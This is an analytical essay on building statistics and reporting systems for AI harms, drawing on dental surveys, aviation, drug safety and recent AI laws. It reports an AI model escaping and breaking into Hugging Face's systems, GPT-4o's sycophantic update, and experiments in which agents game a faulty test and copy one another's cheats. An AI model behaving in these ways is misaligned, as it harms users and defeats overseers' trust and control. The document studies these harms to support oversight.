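Some safeguard indicators don't have this weakness. A model can't change how many people use an outdated version or how long its developer takes to respond to a report. Those figures depend on honest records, which an auditor can check. Awareness matters when an indicator includes a judgement that something, such as a crisis referral or a repaired fault, works.

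Sampling real conversations is also a poor way to find rare failures. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain three or four examples of calculator hacking. It would probably contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, even one that could kill people. Developers still need artificial tests for such failures, though these are the tests a model is most likely to detect.

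## Who would have to report AI harms, to whom, and how quickly?

Reporting in the oral health system is mostly voluntary. States send in their survey results, ASTDD checks the methods, and CDC publishes the figures.

This works because states don't compete for customers, so Ohio loses nothing when Michigan's children have better teeth. It also works because state dental directors aren't blamed for cavities, and a bad figure can even help them argue for a bigger budget. Finally, each child goes to school in only one state, so the states' populations don't overlap.

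An AI developer that published an honest count of serious harms would give it to competitors, journalists and the lawyers of people its product had harmed, while a rival that published nothing might look safer. AI companies also share many users, and a single harm can involve several companies.

### What is the AI equivalent of a state?

Anyone designing a register of AI harms has to decide whose reports to count. Each of the four obvious candidates would miss some events and count others twice.

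| Unit | Events it would miss | Events it could count twice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Harm from models that people run on their own computers, or that nobody can trace | Harm from a product that uses two developers' models |
| Deployer | Fraud and other crimes, since criminals don't file reports | Harm from software that one company sells and another uses |
| Sector, such as health or banking | Harm from general chatbots, which belong to no sector | A scam that starts on a social network and ends at a bank |
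| Jurisdiction | Harm in countries with no reporting system | Harm to a person in one country from a system that runs in another |

Deployers would probably hear about the most harms, because people tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a pharmacy's chatbot will probably tell the pharmacy, and the developer of the underlying model may never find out.

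In an invented example of how the duplicates arise, company A develops a model, and company B builds it into software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A woman in a Belgian village has a heart attack, and her phone connects to a mast across the border in France. B's software at the French call centre ranks her call as non-urgent, and she dies before an ambulance arrives. Both companies report the death in France, where the software failed, and in Belgium, where she died.

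One woman died and everyone reported correctly, but adding up the reports gives four deaths. Adding up the companies' totals gives two, since each company recorded one death, and so does adding up the countries' totals.

A register could solve this by counting people instead of reports. It would count each death once, in the country where the person lived, and record A and B as two fields in the same entry. Cancer registries do something similar when a patient gets treatment in another state. But someone still has to notice that the four reports describe one death, which is hard when the companies don't know about each other. KQED reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If both companies had filed reports as soon as they could, the register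 would have had separate entries for a break-in by an unknown attacker and an escaped AI model.

Duplicates become useful once someone has matched them. Suppose that developers report 60 deaths and hospitals report 50, and that 30 deaths appear in both sets. Developers therefore reported 30 of the 50 deaths that hospitals knew about, or 60%. If they were equally likely to report the deaths that hospitals missed, their 60 reports are 60% of the true total:

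estimated deaths = 60 × 50/30 = 100

The two sets contain 80 different deaths, so about 20 are missing from both. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. It would probably underestimate AI harms, because a widely publicised death is more likely to appear in both sets than an obscure one. Even so, the estimate is only possible if a register collects reports from more than one kind of organisation.

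### The duties now in law

The European Union, California and New York have laws that require some reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois. In the table below, the EU rows follow Osborne Clarke's text of the AI Act as amended in July 2026, and the California row follows National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The New York row follows the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU uses "providers" to mean companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name.

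| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The article requires no publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The article requires no publication |
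| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new oversight office |

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

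These deadlines are far shorter than the five years between dental surveys, but they run from when the company learns about the incident, not from when it happens. Suppose a man dies in March and his family first contacts the developer in November. A report ten days later would be on time, but it would arrive eight months after the death. A register should therefore record both when the incident happened and when the company learned of it, and its count for any given month will keep rising for a year or more as late reports arrive. Article 73 lets a company file an incomplete report first and add to it later, so reporting quickly doesn't have to mean reporting less detail.

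### Has Article 73 started?

Published accounts disagree about when the EU AI Act's incident-reporting requirement takes effect. *Article 73*, a page on a website about the Act, gives August 2, 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Both have some basis in the law. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because the article that sets the Act's timetable doesn't postpone it. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the July amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Until then Article 73 applies to practically nobody, so the Latvian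 dates are the better guide.

Even then, the reports will leave out many systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems for uses such as hiring that are already on the market in December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their makers substantially modify them later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using a biased hiring filter from 2027 for years without its maker having to report anything. Makers of AI medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because separate rules cover deaths and injuries from medical devices, so a count of Article 73 reports would miss a patient who died after an AI scanner failed.

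The amendments also changed where some reports go. If one company makes both the model and the product built on it, it usually reports to the AI Office, which must forward the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For example, if a company with its European office in Ireland makes a product that injures someone in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the amended article does not require it to inform Portugal. Counts of reports by receiving country would therefore reflect the location of companies' offices rather than the location of the harm.

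### What have the laws revealed so far?

The one EU report that has become public is OpenAI's report about the hijacked German wiki. Companies may have filed others, but neither EU article requires publication, so outsiders can't tell how many.

California had published no figures by early December 2026 because its first yearly summary isn't due until January 1, 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts the reports themselves from public records requests. The summaries will be anonymous and cover very rare events. If the first one lists three incidents, readers won't know whether they involved one developer or three, or how much people used the models.

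The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of California's law, but it didn't lead to a report. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local story. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that three of the law's four categories clearly don't apply and that the fourth, on models that deceive their developers, may not either. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

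OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the break-in without a legal duty to do so, but a statistic can't depend on voluntary disclosure, because the count would fall whenever companies became less candid.

### Mandatory or voluntary, confidential or public

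Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven design choices: the purpose of the system, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. The purpose influences most of the others. Few systems are good at both helping an industry learn from its mistakes and holding companies responsible for them, because people are less willing to admit mistakes when their admissions can be used against them.

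Aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots and other staff can also report hazards to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA's system has received over two million reports since it began in 1975.

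The railways copied this arrangement, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. AI companies may behave more like railways than airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete intensely, share little about their models, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. Robusto is more optimistic. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes a voluntary, confidential system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that has no regulatory powers and already works with hundreds of companies. Its reports could be a good source of information about near misses and unfamiliar failures, but they couldn't be used to work out how often these happen, because the share that gets reported would be unknown.

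*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using three reporting channels together. Companies would have to report some incidents. Organisations and professionals could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists could report whatever they saw. Every channel would use the same basic fields so that the reports could be combined, and an independent board would investigate the most serious cases.

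Dixon and Frase's best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. This gap exaggerates the effect of the mandate, because the voluntary system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase also say New York's data led to new protocols that cut operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but numbers this small could easily differ by chance.

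Mandates may also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A reporting law for AI would need an equally careful definition, as California's experience with the Hugging Face break-in suggests.

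The most sensible approach is probably to require reports of deaths and serious injuries, and to have a different organisation run a protected voluntary channel for near misses. Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may not want to encourage reports that make it look ineffective, and a neutral host has less reason to worry about this. California already partly separates the roles, because the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law. The public can also use its reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but only for the few events that count as critical safety incidents.

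The choice between confidential and public reporting is easier if the person harmed, the employee who reports and the company are treated separately. The person harmed and the employee need privacy, but the company mostly doesn't, at least for confirmed cases, and naming it makes the figures useful. NOHSS protects every child's identity but names every state. If CDC had published only a combined total for all the states, no health department could have learned from the figures that it was doing worse than its neighbours.

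### Who could check a company's figures?

ASTDD checks whether a state followed the agreed method. The main worry with a company's incident count is that it may omit cases, so a checker would have to search the company's own records for them.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 serious complaints in a year and reports 1,200 incidents. Auditors draw 1,000 of the complaints at random and find 20 that meet the definition of an incident, of which the company reported 12. The estimated total is therefore 2,000 incidents, with a reporting rate of 60%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the auditors would need a larger sample to compare two companies. But a regulator would still learn much more from this rough check than from the 1,200 reports alone. The check would miss people who never complained.

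Some outsiders now have the kind of access this would require. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

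In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they can't judge that evidence themselves.

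An incident audit would check whether a company has counted every injured user, whereas METR has been assessing the risks of building and using advanced models. The company also chose its evaluators, and an arrangement with one company doesn't allow a comparison with its rivals. For an audit to do what ASTDD's review does, every large company would need to accept the same one and have no power to redact four results: the number of incidents, the exposure, the definition and the estimated reporting rate.

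ASTDD isn't fully independent either, but states have much less to gain from hiding tooth decay than companies have from hiding deaths, so checks on companies need to be stricter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they claim. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information on serious incidents.

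European authorities will have stronger legal powers. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to develop it, and the AI Office can inspect some companies remotely or on site. Documentation and training data would not reveal an unreported injury, so inspectors would also need to ask for complaints and usage records.

### Cost, liability and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object that they will have to fill in the same form many times. Wei and Heim describe American rules on cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. In the case of the Belgian woman, two companies filed four reports about one death. A single point of contact would help. The US Coast Guard already runs one for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. California's law takes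 a step toward this by letting the state accept reports made under equivalent federal rules.

Reporting every minor harm would burden small deployers, even with a single form. A regulator could instead ask a few hundred randomly chosen deployers to keep full records for a month, much as a sample of hospitals is used to track consumer product injuries. All other deployers would report only deaths and serious injuries, which most would never have.

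Liability is a harder problem, because a company that reports a death may be giving the family's lawyers their best evidence. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies may also respond to a reporting duty by keeping fewer records, which would make the figures less reliable and leave victims with less evidence.

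The law could prevent a company's report from being used as an admission of fault without protecting the facts in it. A family could still obtain the chatbot's logs through a court. Companies would have to keep those logs for a fixed period, and deleting them early would be illegal. Some companies would still stay silent and hope that nobody noticed. The random audit would discourage this, because reporting a death is safer for a company if auditors are likely to find it anyway.

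Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold some information, such as how a company trained its model or how someone got past its safeguards, but a weak reason to withhold the number of people harmed, which would barely help a competitor build a better model. Exposure figures are more sensitive because they show how fast a product is growing. A regulator could keep those figures confidential and publish only the harm rate and its margin of error. California's summaries must leave out trade secrets, so the state will have to decide whether a company's harm rate counts as one.

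## How would harms that are rare, sudden or new be noticed?

Tooth decay develops slowly, so a state will get much the same result whether it screens third-graders in October or in March, and a trend will still be visible five years later. An AI fault can reach every user in a day and disappear within a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

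The fault lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. A survey on one random day every five years would have had a 0.3% chance (5/1,826) of falling in that period, and even a monthly one-day survey would probably have missed it. The EU's usual 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident is also longer than the fault lasted.

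More frequent surveys would not have been enough, because OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The results of its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A survey of user satisfaction might well have shown the fault as an improvement.

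OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process. A fixed indicator can track a harm like sycophancy once someone has recognised it, but a surveillance system also needs a way to detect harms that nobody has thought to measure.

### How many people would a survey need?

Other harms last long enough for a survey but affect very few people. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its users each year, so that *p* = 0.00001. If a survey chooses *n* users at random, the chance that it includes no one who was harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, that must equal 5%:

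(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 300,000

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*.

If a chatbot with 500 million users harmed one in 100,000 of them each year, it would harm 5,000 people a year. Gallup's survey of 15,925 young people would have had only a 15% chance of including at least one case.

A single case would also give a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If a survey of 300,000 people found exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. Mistaken answers would be a bigger problem. If one unharmed person in 1,000 wrongly reported the harm, the survey would collect about 300 false cases and three real ones.

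NASA ran into this problem when it surveyed airline pilots by telephone between 2001 and 2004. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* examined their answers about landing without clearance. In all, 161 pilots reported 541 such landings, but four of them accounted for 363. One claimed 303 in a period when they flew fewer than 14 flights.

### Failures that happen together

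AI failures are often connected because many products use the same model. Suppose 50 products each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, only about 0.2% of years will have none (0.99⁶⁰⁰). If all 50 products use one model and fail together, about 89% of years will have none (0.99¹²), but when a fault occurs it will affect all 50 products. The average number of faults is the same in both cases. A good result in one annual survey is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when products share a model.

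AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the bad test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

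In one experiment, teams of agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid controlled what agents saw, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without seeing an accepted cheat and 86% of the time after seeing one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the bad test in all 84 cases.

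Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was set up to cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

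Early warnings worked much better than late ones. In a separate experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already marked it as accepted.

These results may not carry over to ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with a bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that this month's number of cases predicts next month's.

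### Systems that wait for reports

Medicine and aviation have long dealt with rare and unexpected harms by letting people report them at any time. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support similar reporting for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm.

Patients, clinicians and manufacturers send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace seven databases, with reports appearing in real time instead of every quarter.

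FDA staff look for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a product may carry an unrecognised risk. The agency publishes a quarterly list of potential signals. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm. If further evaluation supports the link, FDA can require a new warning on the label, ask for more data, or have the drug taken off the market.

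Aviation's confidential reporting system began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia on December 1, 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Similarly, if a bank and a hospital used the same AI model for their chatbots today and the bank found a dangerous fault, the hospital might not hear about it.

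The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. A pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself. NASA took over that role and began operations in April 1976. The FAA gives limited immunity to people who report, but only if they do so within ten days of the incident.

NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. An analyst screens each one, and NASA alerts the responsible organisation if a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing. It has issued over 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Reports that don't lead to an alert can still be useful for research and training.

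Healthcare now has a voluntary channel for AI errors too. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, has run a confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. It expanded the network to cover AI in August 2026, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026). Clinicians can report an error even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about wider risks.

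ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, so these figures are not good estimates for all hospitals. But the number who were unsure suggests that many errors will go unreported because nobody recognises them.

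### Finding a signal in the reports

When a register holds thousands of reports, investigators need a way to decide which to examine first. One method is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular condition with that condition's share of reports in the wider database. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method using British drug reports.

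Suppose a register receives 600 reports about one chatbot, of which 30 concern self-harm. It also has 4,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 40 concern self-harm:

this chatbot: 30/600 = 5%

other chatbots: 40/4,000 = 1%

proportional reporting ratio = 5%/1% = 5

Self-harm makes up five times as large a share of this chatbot's reports as of the comparison reports. For a signal, Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two shares were equal. Here it is about 56, so the example easily qualifies.

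The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the same ratio to screen its own database. A study in EMA's catalogue counts a result as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval in this example is about 3.1 to 8.0.

The main advantage of the ratio is that it can be calculated without knowing how many people use each chatbot. If the number of people using this chatbot doubled and nothing else changed, there would be about 60 self-harm reports out of 1,200, and the ratio would still be 5. The same would happen if its users became twice as likely to report every kind of problem.

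But the ratio does not show that the chatbot is five times as dangerous. Suppose it has 30 million users and the others have 20 million between them:

| | This chatbot | Other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm reports per million users | 1 | 2 |
| All reports per million users | 20 | 200 |
| Self-harm as a share of reports | 5% | 1% |

This chatbot has half as many self-harm reports per user, but its ratio is high because its users rarely complain about anything else. Even the reports per million users are not rates of harm, because the share of harms that people report is unknown. FDA gives a similar warning about its drug reports, saying that true incidence "cannot be determined from this reporting system alone", as quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review.

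Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If a billing error led to another 3,000 reports about this chatbot, self-harm would account for only 30 of 3,600 reports, and the ratio would drop to 0.83. A register could avoid this by leaving billing complaints out of the calculation.

Faults in a shared model are harder to find by comparing products. If the same fault affected the other chatbots and they had 200 self-harm reports out of 4,000, the ratio would be 1 even though self-harm reports had become much more common for all of them. The register should therefore also compare each product with its own past. After a sudden update, the product's reports from the week before may be a better comparison than another company's reports.

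### Would most of the reports be noise?

Anyone can send a voluntary report, and many will be wrong, incomplete or trivial. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues support reporting for AI but warn that broad or ambiguous rules could flood a reporting system with poor data. They recommend requiring reports at first only for a narrow set of severe events.

Searching for patterns also creates false alarms. A register that tracked 50 kinds of harm across 200 products would have 10,000 combinations to check. If every combination had plenty of reports and no product were unusual, about 230 combinations would still, by chance, have a higher share than expected and a chi-squared value above 4. Requiring a ratio of at least 2 would remove many of these, but staff would still need to put the most serious harms first.

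The drug data suggest that the number of signals to investigate is manageable. Evans and colleagues tested their method on the 15 new drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, which shows that the method can pick out real effects. Another 13% were probably due to the patient's disease, and the remaining 17%, about 82 signals over three years, needed further evaluation.

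Reports of harm from AI would include an equivalent of the 13%, such as reports of loneliness from people who were lonely before they tried a companion chatbot.

The objection is much stronger when someone uses the number of reports to measure danger. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that its system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA considered the growth in 2023 a good sign. The FAA advises against using these reports to determine trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

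Too few reports may be a bigger problem than too many unhelpful ones. Extra analysts can sort through unhelpful reports, but the FAA's first programme had nothing to analyse. Good coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But a pilot often knows when the plane has hit a bird, while a user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery without noticing any harm. Voluntary reports, like news-based databases, will probably be best at revealing AI harms that are obvious to the person affected, though they don't depend on a journalist taking an interest.

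### Adding a survey to the alarm

A reporting system can reveal a new harm, and a survey can then measure how common it is if enough people are affected. NASA tried to combine the two with a telephone survey of pilots. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that NASA wanted the survey to complement existing safety databases and track event rates over time. SpaceNews reports that the survey reached 29,000 pilots.

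NASA's survey of pilots never became permanent. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) recommended against using the public data for rates or trends because the sample had too many pilots of wide-body aircraft, some questions were vague, and interviewers had not caught impossible answers. GAO was more positive about the design and thought that a new survey could overcome the problems. Both reviews support the idea of surveying pilots, but the project suggests that the survey may be harder to run well than the alarm.

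An AI register could check conversations instead of relying on memory. Suppose reports of excessive agreement rise after an update. Reviewers could draw 2,000 random conversations from the week before and 2,000 from the week after. If the share with a harmful response rose from 5% to 8%, the increase would be 3 percentage points, give or take about 1.5 points. At ten minutes a conversation, 20 reviewers could finish in about a week. They would need access arranged in advance, and the company would have to keep the conversations long enough.

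The periodic survey would still be needed for common harms that build up gradually, such as lost skills, because they may never cause a rise in reports. But neither the survey nor the extra 4,000 conversations would be large enough to detect a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people. For harms that rare, investigators would have to follow up individual reports and look for similar cases in medical or police records.
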